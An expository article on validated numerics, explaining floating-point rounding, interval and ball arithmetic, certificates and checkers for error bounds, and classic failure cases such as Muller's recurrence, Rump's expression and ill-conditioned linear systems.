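# Validated numerics: error bounds that a simple checker can confirm

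## What it takes to certify a numerical answer

Validated numerics is the branch of computing in which a program returns a number together with a proved bound on its error. Mathematicians use it when a proof requires more arithmetic than anyone can do by hand, as the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing does. Its main tool, interval arithmetic, dates from the mid-twentieth century. A newer use is checking the results of AI systems, which now produce many numerical answers. A user who cannot audit the system might still trust a result if it came with an error bound that a small, independent program could confirm.

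Suppose a program or a language model gives 0.7468 as the area under the curve e^(−x²) between x = 0 and x = 1. All four digits are correct. The trapezium rule, which replaces the curve with straight segments, gives 0.7462 if it uses ten strips, and the last digit is wrong. A reader who sees only one of these numbers cannot tell how many of its digits are correct.

Some error is unavoidable in numerical work, which is why von Neumann and Goldstine (1947), in *Numerical Inverting of Matrices of High Order*, called a numerical solution "meaningless, unless there is an estimate of the total error". They traced the error to four sources. First, the equations may misdescribe the world, a problem they left to the science the equations came from, as validated numerics also does. Second, data error comes from measured inputs. Third, truncation error comes from stopping an infinite process early or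 replacing a curve with ten straight segments. Fourth, rounding error arises because a machine keeps a fixed number of digits, and unlike data error, which enters once with the inputs, it is introduced anew at nearly every operation.

### Floating-point arithmetic

Computers mostly store real numbers in floating-point form, as ±m·β^(e−t), where β is the base (nearly always 2), m is a whole number of at most t digits, and e is an exponent with a limited range. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. Even 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so a program stores a nearby number in its place.

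Since 1985, the IEEE 754 standard has required basic operations to return, by default, the floating-point number nearest to the exact result. Without some such rule, no proof could rely on machine arithmetic. In a survey of the field, Rump (2010) gives the example of an eight-digit pocket calculator that subtracts 999,999.93 from 1,000,000 and shows 0.1 instead of 0.07, because it drops the final 3 before subtracting.

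Write fl(a op b) for the computed result of an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. The standard model of rounding is then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + d), with |d| ≤ u.

The constant u is the unit roundoff, which *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) gives as 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, for double precision. Each operation is therefore accurate to nearly sixteen significant digits.

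*Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) states that the model holds only when neither overflow nor underflow occurs. The square of 10⁻²⁰⁰ is smaller than any positive double-precision number, so the machine returns zero, a relative error of 100%. An extra absolute term, as in *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026), repairs this case. In double precision with rounding to nearest, that term is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵. No small correction term can repair overflow. For example, the machine returns infinity for the square of 10²⁰⁰ because the result exceeds the largest finite number, about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸.

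A bound on one operation is also some way from a bound on a thousand. For a sum of n numbers xᵢ, the model leads to the classical estimate

error ≤ γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|), where γ = (n−1)u / (1 − (n−1)u).

The trouble usually comes from the sum of absolute values, since γ is only about 10⁻¹⁰ for a million terms. If positive and negative terms nearly cancel, the true sum may be far smaller than the sum of absolute values, and a small absolute error becomes a large relative one. Rump's survey shows this happening in the standard quadratic formula. For x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, the root smaller in magnitude is −1.00 × 10⁻⁸ to three digits. The formula computes it by subtracting two numbers that agree in almost every digit, so double precision returns −7.45 × 10⁻⁹, without a warning.

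### Interval and ball arithmetic

One could follow every d through a computation with pen and paper. People do, but it is slow work and easy to get wrong. Interval arithmetic hands the bookkeeping to the machine. It replaces each number by a pair of endpoints with the exact value somewhere between them, and it computes with the pairs. Tucker (2005), in *Validated Numerics for Pedestrians*, gives the rules:

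- [a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
- [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
- [a, b] × [c, d] = [min(ac, ad, bc, bd), max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]
- [a, b] ÷ [c, d] = [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain 0

The new endpoints may also need rounding. The program rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, which is called outward rounding, and IEEE 754 provides rounding modes for this. Some programs don't change the rounding mode and instead move each endpoint outward to the next representable number, as *A computer-assisted proof of one-cell snaking and lattice trapping* (2026) does.

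Interval arithmetic is useful because of the inclusion property, which means that if x lies in X and y lies in Y, then x op y lies in X op Y. When this holds at every step of a calculation, the last interval contains the exact result for every choice of inputs from the starting intervals. Functions such as the sine need enclosures with their own proofs. Rump believes that today's function libraries are accurate to the second-to-last bit, but he will not use their output as it stands in a proof because nobody has proved that accuracy.

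The area from the opening example makes a small test. It equals the series

1 − 1/3 + 1/10 − 1/42 + 1/216 − 1/1320 + 1/9360 − …

The terms of the series alternate in sign and shrink, so the omitted remainder lies between zero and the first omitted term. As an example, we use a machine that keeps three significant decimal digits.

1. The fraction 1/3 lies in [0.333, 0.334], so 1 − 1/3 lies in [0.666, 0.667].
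2. Adding 1/10 gives [0.766, 0.767].
3. The fraction 1/42 lies in [0.0238, 0.0239]. Subtracting it gives [0.7421, 0.7432], which rounds outward to [0.742, 0.744].
4. The omitted terms together lie between 0 and 1/216, hence in [0, 0.00463]. Adding that interval and rounding outward gives [0.742, 0.749].

The area therefore lies between 0.742 and 0.749, and the proof covers both truncation and rounding. Including the term 1/216 narrows the enclosure to [0.745, 0.749]. Adding 1/1320 widens it slightly, to [0.745, 0.750], because the truncation error is by then smaller than one unit in the third digit and each further operation adds rounding error. Narrowing the enclosure further requires carrying more digits.

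Ball arithmetic stores the same information as a midpoint and a radius, [m ± r]. Johansson (2016), in *Arb*, a paper on the software library of that name, gives the example

π ∈ [3.14159265358979323846264338328 ± 1.07·10⁻³⁰].

Only the midpoint of a ball needs full precision. Arb stores the radius's digits in just 30 bits, so at high precision computing with a ball takes barely more work than computing with an ordinary floating-point number, while a pair of endpoints takes about twice as much. To add two balls, the program adds and rounds the midpoints, then adds the radii and a bound on the rounding error. When it multiplies balls with midpoints m₁ and m₂ and radii r₁ and r₂, the new radius is |m₁|r₂ + |m₂|r₁ + r₁r₂, plus a bound on the rounding error.

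Neither the endpoint form nor the ball form always gives the narrower interval. With three-digit arithmetic, the endpoint form of [2.31, 2.33] × [3.74, 3.76] rounds outward to [8.63, 8.77], and Rump computes that the ball form, 8.7 ± 0.0608, is 13% narrower. But for [1, 3] × [5, 9], the endpoint form gives the exact range, [5, 27], while the ball form gives [1, 27].

### Overestimation

The expression x − x equals 0 for every x in [0, 1], but the subtraction rule gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The extra width arises because the rule treats the two copies of x as if they could vary independently, not because of rounding. Numerical analysts call this overestimation, and here it makes the enclosure useless, though still correct. If each variable occurs only once in an expression, interval evaluation gives the exact range, apart from rounding, but most expressions of interest repeat variables.

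Overestimation can ruin a method that works well in ordinary arithmetic. Newton's method finds √2 to sixteen figures within five steps from any starting point in [1, 2]. When Rump replaces every operation with its interval counterpart and starts from [1.4, 1.5], the enclosure grows to [−12.2, 8.5] after five steps. If one rewrites the step so that the wide interval enters only through the derivative, four steps from [1, 2] enclose √2 between 1.41421356237309 and 1.41421356237310. As a rule of thumb, replacing the operations in existing code with interval operations is likely to fail, and such attempts account for a fair part of the poor reputation of intervals.

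One of the two standard ways to reduce the excess is subdivision. If [0, 1] is cut into ten equal pieces, the rule puts x − x in [−0.1, 0.1] on each piece; with a thousand pieces, the bound is [−0.001, 0.001]. Tucker states a general theorem that, for suitably regular functions, the excess shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the pieces. Rump tries a function built around a hyperbolic sine, whose true maximum over [0, 4] is 6.72. Direct evaluation over the whole interval gives an upper bound of about 4 × 10¹³. Repeated halving, combined with a test for pieces on which the function only rises or only falls, brings the bound down to 6.83 after 159 evaluations. Subdivision requires far more computation when there are many variables, since a hundred pieces along each of six axes make 10¹² boxes.

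The other cure is a Taylor form, which is a polynomial around a midpoint c plus an interval that bounds the remainder. The simplest version encloses f over X by f(c) + F′(X)·(X − c), where F′(X) encloses the derivative. For x − x the derivative is 1 − 1 = 0, so the enclosure is exactly 0. In general the excess now falls with the square of the width, so halving a piece cuts the excess to about a quarter. The method requires a bound on derivatives, which programs can work out automatically.

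When an enclosure is too wide because of rounding, computing with more digits narrows it. Johansson's example is sin(π + e^(−10000)), whose first 4,342 decimal places are all zeros. The program starts at 64 bits and doubles the precision until the enclosure is narrow enough. The first eight attempts give intervals that contain zero. The ninth, at 16,384 bits, gives −1.13548386531474 × 10⁻⁴³⁴³. Nobody has to guess the precision in advance, because the program can check the width of each enclosure to decide whether to continue.

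### Certificates and checkers

The methods above compute the error bound alongside the answer, from the first step to the last, so trusting the bound means trusting the whole program or running it again. The other approach is to find the answer by any method and check it afterwards. *Rounding-off Errors in Matrix Processes* (Turing, 1948) drew a related distinction between bounding the error of a result already obtained, for instance by multiplying a supposed inverse by the original matrix, and predicting how accurate a method will be.

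A check made afterwards does not depend on where the answer came from, so it can be applied to a language model's guess as well as to the output of a careful algorithm. The proof of one-cell snaking mentioned earlier checks its square roots this way. Its program computes a square root with an ordinary library and treats the result as a guess. It then squares the two proposed endpoints, with outward rounding, and widens the interval until the lower endpoint's square is certainly no larger than the original number and the upper endpoint's square is certainly no smaller. A bug in the library's square root could slow the program down, but it could not produce an interval that excludes the true root.

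A certificate is data supplied with an answer so that someone can confirm the answer without trusting whoever produced it. The checker is the program that reads the answer and certificate and accepts or rejects them together. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) illustrates the idea with greatest common divisors. Suppose the answer is that 252 and 198 have greatest common divisor 18, and the certificate is the pair 4 and −5. The checker can confirm this without searching for divisors, by verifying that 18 divides both numbers and that 4·252 − 5·198 = 18. Any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 4·252 − 5·198, which is 18, so no common divisor is larger than 18.

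The area under e^(−x²) can have a certificate of the same kind. Suppose the claim is that the area lies between 0.7467 and 0.7469, and the certificate is the number 7. The checker adds the first six terms of the series, then the first seven, as exact fractions. The sums are about 0.74673 and 0.74684. The area lies between them because the series alternates, and both fall inside the claimed interval, so the checker accepts. If the claim were "between 0.7461 and 0.7463", around the trapezium value, the checker would reject it for any number of terms.

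A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if every true claim has some certificate that it accepts. Soundness is essential, but numerical checkers often have to give up completeness because, as Rump puts it, verification methods solve well-posed problems. Estimates can prove that a matrix is invertible but not that it is singular, because an arbitrarily small change to the entries could make a singular matrix invertible. Likewise, a narrow enclosure can show that a quantity differs from zero, but even a narrower one cannot show that it equals zero. A rejection therefore doesn't show that the claim is false.

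Overestimation can make a checker reject true claims (a loss of completeness), but careless rounding is worse because it can make the checker accept false ones (a loss of soundness). For example, a checker that tests inequalities in ordinary double precision accepts the false claim 10¹⁶ + 1 ≤ 10¹⁶, because neighbouring floating-point numbers of that size are 2 apart and the left-hand side rounds to 10¹⁶. Evidence that ignores rounding in this way is a naive certificate. With outward rounding, the left-hand side becomes the interval [10¹⁶, 10¹⁶ + 2], and the checker correctly rejects the claim because the upper bound exceeds 10¹⁶.

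A mistake can also occur before the first operation. In INTLAB, Rump's interval toolbox for MATLAB, the command intval(0.1) produces an interval that does not contain 0.1, because MATLAB rounds the input before the toolbox receives it. Even if every later step is correct, the final bound will be for a different number. To avoid this, the user has to pass 0.1 as text.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted certificate to prove its claim. It consists of the checker, its arithmetic library, the hardware, and the statement of the problem. Recent proofs have begun to list their trusted bases. *Chebyshev-Exact Acceleration under Hessian Variation, II* (2026) lists its computational kernels, its lemmas, the compiler and runtimes, two arithmetic libraries and the floating-point environment. *Unimodality of Forest Independence Polynomials* (2026) relies on much less for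 the steps that Lean, a proof assistant, evaluates, needing only Lean's small core program and three standard axioms. By contrast, *Directed Wada cascade in systems with discrete scale invariance* (2026) states that its code has no formal verification, so a certificate is "as reliable as the program that produced it".

Johansson compared Arb with MPFR, a mature and widely used library, on random inputs and found wrong results in MPFR for square roots, Bessel functions and the Riemann zeta function. Two of the three bugs came from faulty error analysis, which was supposed to guarantee the digits.

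One defence is to run the check again on different software. *Refuting the QAOA fixed-angle conjecture* (2026), a paper on a quantum optimisation algorithm, builds its certificate with Arb and confirms it with a separate checker that uses interval arithmetic from another library. The certificate in *Mahler measures at interior CM points* (2026) is a finite list of parameter blocks with an enclosure for each, which anyone can recompute with interval software of their choice. This guards against a bug in one library, but not against a false lemma that both checks rely on. Another defence is to prove the checker correct, as the 2013 framework does. This is far more practical for a short checker than for the program that found the answer.

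### From hand analysis to software libraries

Rigorous error analysis is older than the computer; Rump traces it to Gauss in *Theoretical and practical aspects of computer arithmetic*. Von Neumann and Goldstine applied it to computers in 1947, estimating that inverting matrices of order 15, 50 and 150 would usually lose 8, 10 and 12 decimal digits. A year later, Turing found that errors in the usual elimination method are normally moderate, though many had feared that they grow exponentially. Young had published interval operations in 1931, but without rounding the endpoints. Teruo Sunaga's master's thesis of 1956 included outward rounding and the inclusion property, but it was handwritten in Japanese and few people read it. Ramon Moore's doctoral thesis of 1962 and his book of 1966 made the subject known, and from 1977 his tests allowed a computer to prove that a solution exists within given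 bounds.

Most users now rely on libraries. Arb became part of the larger FLINT library with the release that Johansson announced in October 2023 (*FLINT 3.0.0*). *Non-uniqueness for the Complex Ginzburg-Landau Equation* (2026) uses Arb together with CAPD, a library for rigorously integrating differential equations. *Lagrange points of the restricted three-body problem in spaces of constant curvature* (2026) uses IntervalArithmetic.jl, a Julia package.

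## Muller's recurrence and Rump's expression: wrong numbers that look right

Around 1980 the French computer scientist Jean-Michel Muller devised a short calculation that goes badly wrong in floating-point arithmetic without any warning. Rump constructed another in 1983. Both are contrived, and most calculations are far more accurate. But because the exact answers to these two are known, we can use them to see which of the checks people ordinarily rely on a wrong answer would pass.

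### Muller's recurrence

Muller's sequence starts from x(0) = 2 and x(1) = −4, and each later term comes from the two before it:

x(n+1) = 111 − 1130/x(n) + 3000/(x(n)·x(n−1)).

The exact terms settle slowly towards 6. Brisebarre, de Dinechin and colleagues (2009), in *Floating-Point Arithmetic*, a textbook that Muller co-wrote, ran the recurrence in double precision on a Pentium 4 and obtained these values:

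| n | Computed x(n) | Exact x(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 10 | 6.27443866 | 6.27443860 |
| 11 | 6.21869677 | 6.21869574 |
| 15 | 6.1661 | 6.0947 |
| 16 | 7.2357 | 6.0777 |
| 17 | 22.0696 | 6.0639 |
| 18 | 78.5849 | 6.0527 |
| 20 | 99.8986 | 6.0360 |
| 30 | 99.99999999999994 | 6.0056 |

Anyone who looked only at the later terms would conclude that the limit is 100. Putting 100 back into the recurrence does not expose the mistake either, since 111 − 11.3 + 0.3 is exactly 100. (A small residual is a naive certificate too, and the next section takes it up.)

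To see where the 100 comes from, write each term as a ratio, x(n) = y(n+1)/y(n), as Kahan (2006), in *How Futile are Mindless Assessments of Roundoff in Floating-Point Computation?*, does for a close variant. Substituting this and multiplying through by y(n+1) turns the recurrence into a linear one:

y(n+2) = 111·y(n+1) − 1130·y(n) + 3000·y(n−1).

Trying y(n) = zⁿ leads to z³ − 111z² + 1130z − 3000 = 0, which factors as (z − 5)(z − 6)(z − 100) = 0. The general solution for y is therefore a mixture of powers of 5, 6 and 100, and

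x(n) = (α·100ⁿ⁺¹ + β·6ⁿ⁺¹ + γ·5ⁿ⁺¹) / (α·100ⁿ + β·6ⁿ + γ·5ⁿ).

Only the proportions of α, β and γ matter, so two starting values fix them. Muller chose 2 and −4 to make α exactly zero, with β = −3 and γ = 4. The formula then gives x(0) = (−18 + 20)/(−3 + 4) = 2 and x(1) = (−108 + 100)/(−18 + 20) = −4, as it should. With α gone, it simplifies to

x(n) = 6 + 4·5ⁿ/(3·6ⁿ − 4·5ⁿ).

The second part shrinks roughly like (5/6)ⁿ. At n = 100 it is about 1.61 × 10⁻⁸, so x(100) is 6.0000000161 to ten decimal places.

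A computer cannot keep α at zero because it has to round x(3), which is 347/37. The rounded number belongs to a slightly different solution, with a tiny but nonzero α. The 100-part then grows relative to the 6-part by a factor of 100/6, or nearly 17, at every step. In the table, the error is 6.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x(10) and sixteen times larger, 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, at x(11). Once the 100-part dominates, the other two parts fade just as quickly, and the sequence becomes stable at the wrong value, where new rounding errors no longer do any harm.

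Carrying more digits makes the initial α smaller but does not remove it. Over a hundred steps the growth factor is (100/6)¹⁰⁰, about 10¹²², so getting even the first digit of x(100) right should take more than 120 digits. *BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026), a paper on a numerical toolkit operated by a language model, reports results that match this estimate. The computed x(100) prints as exactly 100 at both 16 and 50 digits. It stays near 100 up to about a hundred digits and settles near 6 only beyond roughly 120. The result at 300 digits is correct, but nothing in the output distinguishes it from the wrong results at 16 and 50.

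Kahan's variant starts from 4 and 4.25 and tends to 5. Its next term is 76/17. Starting one term later, from 4.25 and 76/17, should give the same limit, but the machine has to round 76/17 first, and from the rounded value the sequence tends to 100 even in exact arithmetic. INTLAB's intval(0.1) has the same problem, because 0.1 is rounded before the interval calculation begins and the result is for a slightly different input from the one the user typed.

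### The recurrence in ball arithmetic

Schwartz also ran Muller's recurrence with balls, using a program called Baller that is built on Arb.

| Working digits | Floating-point x(100) | Ball for x(100) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100 | radius infinite |
| 50 | 100 | radius infinite |
| 300 | 6.0000000160995649 | 6.0000000160995649 ± 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ |

The midpoints follow the floating-point values, because the machine computes them with the same operations. At 50 digits the midpoint still ends at 100. But the radius grows at each step until the formula has to divide by a ball that contains zero. The quotient could then be any number, so the program sets the radius to infinity. The resulting ball contains every real number, including the true x(100).

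The radius grows faster than the real error. At 300 digits it is 2 × 10⁻²⁵⁶ for x(30) and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁶ for x(100), so it grows by a factor of about 37 per step, while the real error grows by a factor of 17. This is the overestimation described in the previous section. An error in x(n) changes the terms −1130/x(n) and 3000/(x(n)·x(n−1)) in opposite directions, but ball arithmetic adds the two effects as if they reinforced each other. By the hundredth step, the overestimation requires about thirty extra digits, which adds little computation.

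Baller raises the working precision as needed, as Johansson's program did for the sine in the previous section. When asked for 16 digits of x(100), it started at 30 decimal digits and stopped at 240. If it cannot produce the requested digits, it returns a refusal that states which test failed.

### Rump's expression

Rump's example has no loop in which errors could build up. It is a single formula,

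f = 333.75b⁶ + a²(11a²b² − b⁶ − 121b⁴ − 2) + 5.5b⁸ + a/(2b),

with a = 77617 and b = 33096. On an IBM S/370 mainframe, Rump obtained 1.172603 in single precision, 1.1726039400531 in double and 1.172603940053178 in extended precision, which carries about 34 digits. Each run seems to confirm the one before and add a few digits. The true value is −54767/66192, or −0.827396…, so even the sign is wrong.

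The inputs are less arbitrary than they look. They satisfy a² = 5.5b² + 1 exactly. Putting that into the bracket turns it into −b⁶ − 60.5b⁴ + 11b² − 2, and multiplying by a² gives

−5.5b⁸ − 333.75b⁶ − 2.

The first two terms cancel against the rest of the expression, leaving −2 + a/(2b), where a/(2b) is 1.172603…. The answer therefore depends on preserving a 2 in a sum with terms as large as 5.5b⁸, about 7.9 × 10³⁶. Cook (2019), in *rump floating point*, splits the sum into two halves and finds that they agree to 36 figures. A machine that carries fewer figures loses the 2. If the large terms then cancel to exactly zero, as they did on the S/370 at all three precisions, only a/(2b) is left.

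Whether they cancel to zero depends on the details of the arithmetic. *Rump's Example Revisited* (Loh and Walster, 2002) notes that many modern computers do not reproduce the original result. *A remarkable example of catastrophic cancellation unraveled* (Cuyt, Verdonk and colleagues, 2001) traces different answers to different hardware, even at the same nominal precision. The following table adds results from INTLAB's *DEMOPAIR A demonstration of CPair and Double-Double Arithmetic* and from *Making the case for rational numbers ("Rump example")*, a post on the forum of the programming language SWI-Prolog.

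| Arithmetic | Value of f |
|---|---|
| IBM S/370, all three precisions | 1.1726… |
| Double precision in C++, Python, MATLAB and SWI-Prolog | −1.18 × 10²¹ |
| Double precision in C on a Pentium 4 | 5.96 × 10²⁰ |
| Quadruple precision in C++ (34 digits) | 1.1726… |
| Double-double in INTLAB (pairs of doubles, about 32 digits) | 1.1726… |
| Double precision in SWI-Prolog, terms regrouped | 1.1726… |
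| Exact fractions | −0.8274… |

In ordinary double precision, a modern machine evaluates Rump's expression as about −1.18 × 10²¹, which has the right sign only by luck. The result is exactly −2⁷⁰, the gap between neighbouring doubles at the size of 5.5b⁸, so the large terms missed cancelling by one unit in their last place.

Rump later built a second expression for machines that follow IEEE 754, with the same a and b:

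21b² − 2a² + 55b⁴ − 10a²b² + a/(2b).

Its large terms also sum to −2, as one can check from a² = 5.5b² + 1. The IEEE single, double and 80-bit extended formats all give 1.1726…, and *Twofolds in C and C++* (2014) reproduces this on an ordinary compiler. Quadruple precision gives the correct value here because the terms are only about 10²⁰.

### Three naive certificates

People who have no proved error bound often rerun a calculation at higher precision and trust the result if the digits stay the same. For Muller's recurrence, this check accepts a wrong answer whenever both precisions are below about a hundred digits, as 16 and 50 are. It also fails for the second Rump expression in single, double and extended precision. For the original expression, the outcome depends on the machine. The check failed on the S/370, but on Cook's machine single, double and quadruple precision gave −1.86 × 10³⁰,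 −1.18 × 10²¹ and 1.17, which clearly disagree. Comparing only quadruple with double-double would still have shown agreement on a wrong value.

The reason is that two runs of one formula are not independent witnesses. Any non-zero α sends Muller's sequence to 100, whatever its size, and any precision that loses Rump's 2 can leave the same a/(2b) behind. Kahan gives an example in which no increase in precision helps. Let

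Q(x) = |x − √(x²+1)| − 1/(x + √(x²+1)),

which is exactly zero for every real x. Let T(z) = (eᶻ − 1)/z, with T(0) = 1. Then G(x) = T(Q(x)²) is 1 everywhere. In double precision Q comes out as a rounding error of perhaps 10⁻¹⁶, its square is 10⁻³², and e to that power rounds to 1. The computed G is then 0 divided by 10⁻³², which is 0. With twice as many digits Q shrinks to 10⁻³² and its square to 10⁻⁶⁴, and the same thing happens. Kahan evaluated G at the whole numbers from 1 to 9999 and got 0 every time, in double and in extended precision alike.

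Kahan contrived G to defeat the check of rerunning at higher precision, yet he still rates that check "extremely likely to work well" in practice, though slow. That seems right for debugging. A certificate has to meet a stricter standard, because a checker that accepted agreement between precisions would accept the wrong result G = 0. Ball arithmetic does not accept it, but naive interval evaluation of G gives uselessly wide intervals at every precision. A program that kept raising the precision until the interval was narrow would never stop, so it needs a cutoff.

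Agreement between two programs is even weaker evidence if both use the same arithmetic. IEEE 754 fixes the result of each basic operation, so programs that perform the same operations in the same order must return the same number, right or wrong. C++, Python, MATLAB and SWI-Prolog all return −2⁷⁰ for Rump's expression. Brisebarre and colleagues describe a bank account opened with e − 1 dollars. In year n, the bank multiplies the balance by n and deducts one dollar. Their program calculates a balance of $1,201,807,247.41 after 25 years, and a program in *The Unum Number Format* (2017) agrees to the last printed digit. The true balance is about four cents. The machine cannot store e − 1 exactly, and the yearly multiplications increase the initial error by a factor of 25!, or about 1.6 × 10²⁵.

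A second program is a better check if it uses a different method from the first. Exact fractions show that both the 100 from Muller's recurrence and the 1.1726 from Rump's expression are wrong. Regrouping the terms of Rump's expression also shows that the result −2⁷⁰ is unreliable, because it gives a different answer, although that answer is wrong too. Published values can also agree and be wrong. Rump's survey gives the true value of his expression as −0.827386…, where the fifth decimal should be 9, and *Twofolds in C and C++* repeats the error, presumably by copying it.

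The third naive certificate is an inequality tested in floating-point arithmetic, and it fails on both examples. A checker that computes x(100) at 16 or 50 digits accepts the false claim x(100) > 99. A checker that evaluates Rump's second expression in double precision accepts the false claim that it is positive. Many programmers add a safety margin, for example by requiring a quantity to exceed 10⁻⁶ rather than zero. That doesn't help here, because the computed values are off by 94 for Muller's recurrence and by 10²¹ for Rump's original expression. Choosing a safe margin already requires a bound on the error, which the certificate was meant to supply.

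An inequality can also hold at every floating-point number in a range and still be false. *The Unum Number Format* gives the example of ln|3(1 − x) + 1|, which falls to minus infinity at x = 4/3. Its lowest computed value at any double within 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of that point is −36.04, so the claim that the function stays above −37 passes every test at those doubles. The arithmetic inside the logarithm is exact at all of them, but 4/3 itself is not a double, so it is never tested. Interval arithmetic catches this error because it evaluates the function over a whole interval. If the interval includes 4/3, the computed range of the logarithm's argument includes zero, and the lower bound becomes minus infinity.

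### Enclosures that are correct but too wide

Interval arithmetic fails by returning a range too wide to be useful. The SWI-Prolog post evaluates Rump's original expression with double-precision intervals and obtains roughly [−9.4 × 10²¹, 8.3 × 10²¹], which contains the true value. The endpoints are −8 and 7 times 2⁷⁰, so the interval reflects only a handful of rounding errors in the largest terms. The user can at least see from the width that the calculation has not determined any digit of the answer.

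An interval can be wide because of the formula used, even when the problem itself is not hard. For x² + 10⁸x + 1 = 0, the quadratic from the previous section, Rump finds that the interval version of the usual formula puts the smaller root between −1.491 × 10⁻⁸ and −0.745 × 10⁻⁸. An equivalent formula that avoids the subtraction gives a narrow enclosure in the same arithmetic.

Sometimes floating-point values are accurate but the intervals become far too wide. *Optimization hierarchies for distance-avoiding sets in compact spaces* (2023) evaluates a family of polynomials by a recurrence that, like Muller's, computes each member from the previous two. This recurrence is stable, and double precision gives accurate values even at very high degrees, but in interval arithmetic the error bound can grow exponentially with the degree. Intervals would have worked at very high precision, but slowly.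 The paper instead runs its verification in high-precision floating-point arithmetic. It justifies this by arguing that the recurrence amounts to solving a well-conditioned triangular system, for which published error analysis shows the error to be very small. The argument is reasonable, but it adds a piece of hand analysis to the trusted base, whereas interval arithmetic would have computed the error bound automatically.

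Schwartz describes a more extreme case from statistics. A likelihood is the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. It is often a product of hundreds of factors, one per observation, all depending on the same parameter. In one such calculation on linguistic data, ball arithmetic returned an enclosure of width 10²², although the likelihood's true sensitivity to the parameter was only a few hundred.

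For example, suppose 1,000 coin tosses give 500 heads, and the probability of heads, θ, lies in [0.49, 0.51]. The likelihood is θ⁵⁰⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁰⁰. When θ rises, the first factor grows and the second shrinks, so the product changes by less than 20% over the range. Interval arithmetic treats the factors as unrelated, so it allows θ to be 0.51 in the first and 1 − θ to be 0.51 in the second. The upper end of its enclosure is about 10¹⁷ times the lower end.

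A centred Taylor form, which reduced x − x to exactly zero in the previous section, solved the problem. Schwartz's version writes each factor as a truncated series in h, the distance from the midpoint, with a proved bound on the remainder. In the coin example, a head contributes ½(1 + 2h) and a tail ½(1 − 2h). Multiplying one of each gives ¼(1 − 4h²), so the coefficients of h cancel as ordinary numbers before the program substitutes an interval for h. Only the much smaller h² term widens the result. Schwartz turned the method into a routine, included test problems whose known answers any adaptation must reproduce, and has since reused it for mixture models and population genetics.

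### Why enclosures cannot prove equality

If two balls do not overlap, the numbers they enclose are different. If they do overlap, the numbers may be equal or differ slightly, and computing more digits can narrow the possible difference but cannot prove that it is zero. The 300-digit ball for x(100) proves that Muller's hundredth term is not 6. Proving that the limit is 6 takes the algebra, because no ball around a term can establish the limit.

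Exact arithmetic matters when two values are tied. Schwartz compares rival evolutionary trees by the probability of a set of DNA data under each tree, and for some data a symmetry makes two of these probabilities exactly equal. Floating-point arithmetic returns two nearby numbers, and ball arithmetic would return overlapping balls at every precision. Under the simpler models of DNA change, each probability is a ratio of whole numbers, so the toolkit computes both exactly and gets the same fraction.

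An enclosure can prove an equality when something else restricts the possible values. Rump mentions integer data as a partial exception to the rule that verification methods solve only well-posed problems, and the 1983 expression contains an example. Because b is even, the main part of the expression, which is everything except a/(2b), is a whole number. Even an enclosure as loose as [−2.3, −1.8] contains only one whole number, so it proves that the main part equals −2.

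## A linear system: bounding the error of an answer already in hand

Putting a wrong answer back into its equation, which exposed nothing for Muller's recurrence, can fail just as badly on two equations in two unknowns:

x + y = 2
x + 1.0001y = 2.0001

The solution is x = 1, y = 1. Suppose a program returns x = 2, y = 0 instead. Both left-hand sides then equal 2, so the first equation holds exactly and the second is off by 0.0001, even though both unknowns are wrong by 1.

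In matrix form the system is Ax = b, with A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]] and b = (2, 2.0001). The residual of a proposed answer x̂ is r = b − Ax̂, the amount by which x̂ fails to satisfy the equations. For x̂ = (2, 0) the residual is (0, 0.0001), so a checker that accepts every answer with a residual below 0.001 accepts this one, even though it is wrong by 1 in each unknown. Ranking answers by their residuals does not work either. The answer (1.0001, 1.0001) is wrong by only 0.0001 in each unknown, but its residual is about 0.0002, twice that of (2, 0).

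### Residual and condition number

Let e = x − x̂ be the error. Since Ax = b, we have Ae = b − Ax̂ = r, so e = A⁻¹r. The inverse of this A is [[10001, −10000], [−10000, 10000]], so a residual of 0.0001 in the second equation means an error of −1 in x and 1 in y. The graphs of the two equations are almost parallel lines, so a point can lie very close to both while being far from where they cross.

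For a general statement, measure a vector by its largest entry in absolute value, and a matrix by its largest row sum of absolute values, which is the most by which the matrix can enlarge a vector. Both measures are written ‖·‖. The condition number is κ = ‖A‖·‖A⁻¹‖, and

‖x − x̂‖/‖x‖ ≤ κ · ‖r‖/‖b‖.

Here κ is 2.0001 × 20001, or about 40,000. The relative residual of (2, 0) is 0.00005, so the inequality allows a relative error of up to 2, while the actual relative error is 1.

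Turing introduced condition numbers in 1948, with an example of how easily a well-conditioned system can become ill-conditioned. He started from 1.4x + 0.9y = 2.7 and −0.8x + 1.7y = −1.2. Replacing the first equation with the sum of the second and a hundredth of the first leaves the solution unchanged but makes the two equations nearly the same. One of Turing's condition numbers, n times the largest coefficient of A times the largest coefficient of A⁻¹, rises from 1.9 to 188. The determinant is a poor substitute for a condition number, because multiplying both equations of the opening example by 100 raises the determinant of A from 0.0001 to 1 but doesn't change κ.

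A small residual therefore doesn't guarantee an equally small relative error. The solver in *Solving Linear Systems in Õ(mn log κ/ε) Bit Operations* (2026) returns an answer whose residual is at most ε‖b‖, using a number of bit operations that grows with the logarithm of κ/ε. To guarantee a relative error of at most ε, the user would have to request a residual of at most (ε/κ)‖b‖. That would at most double the logarithm, but the user would need a reliable upper bound on κ.

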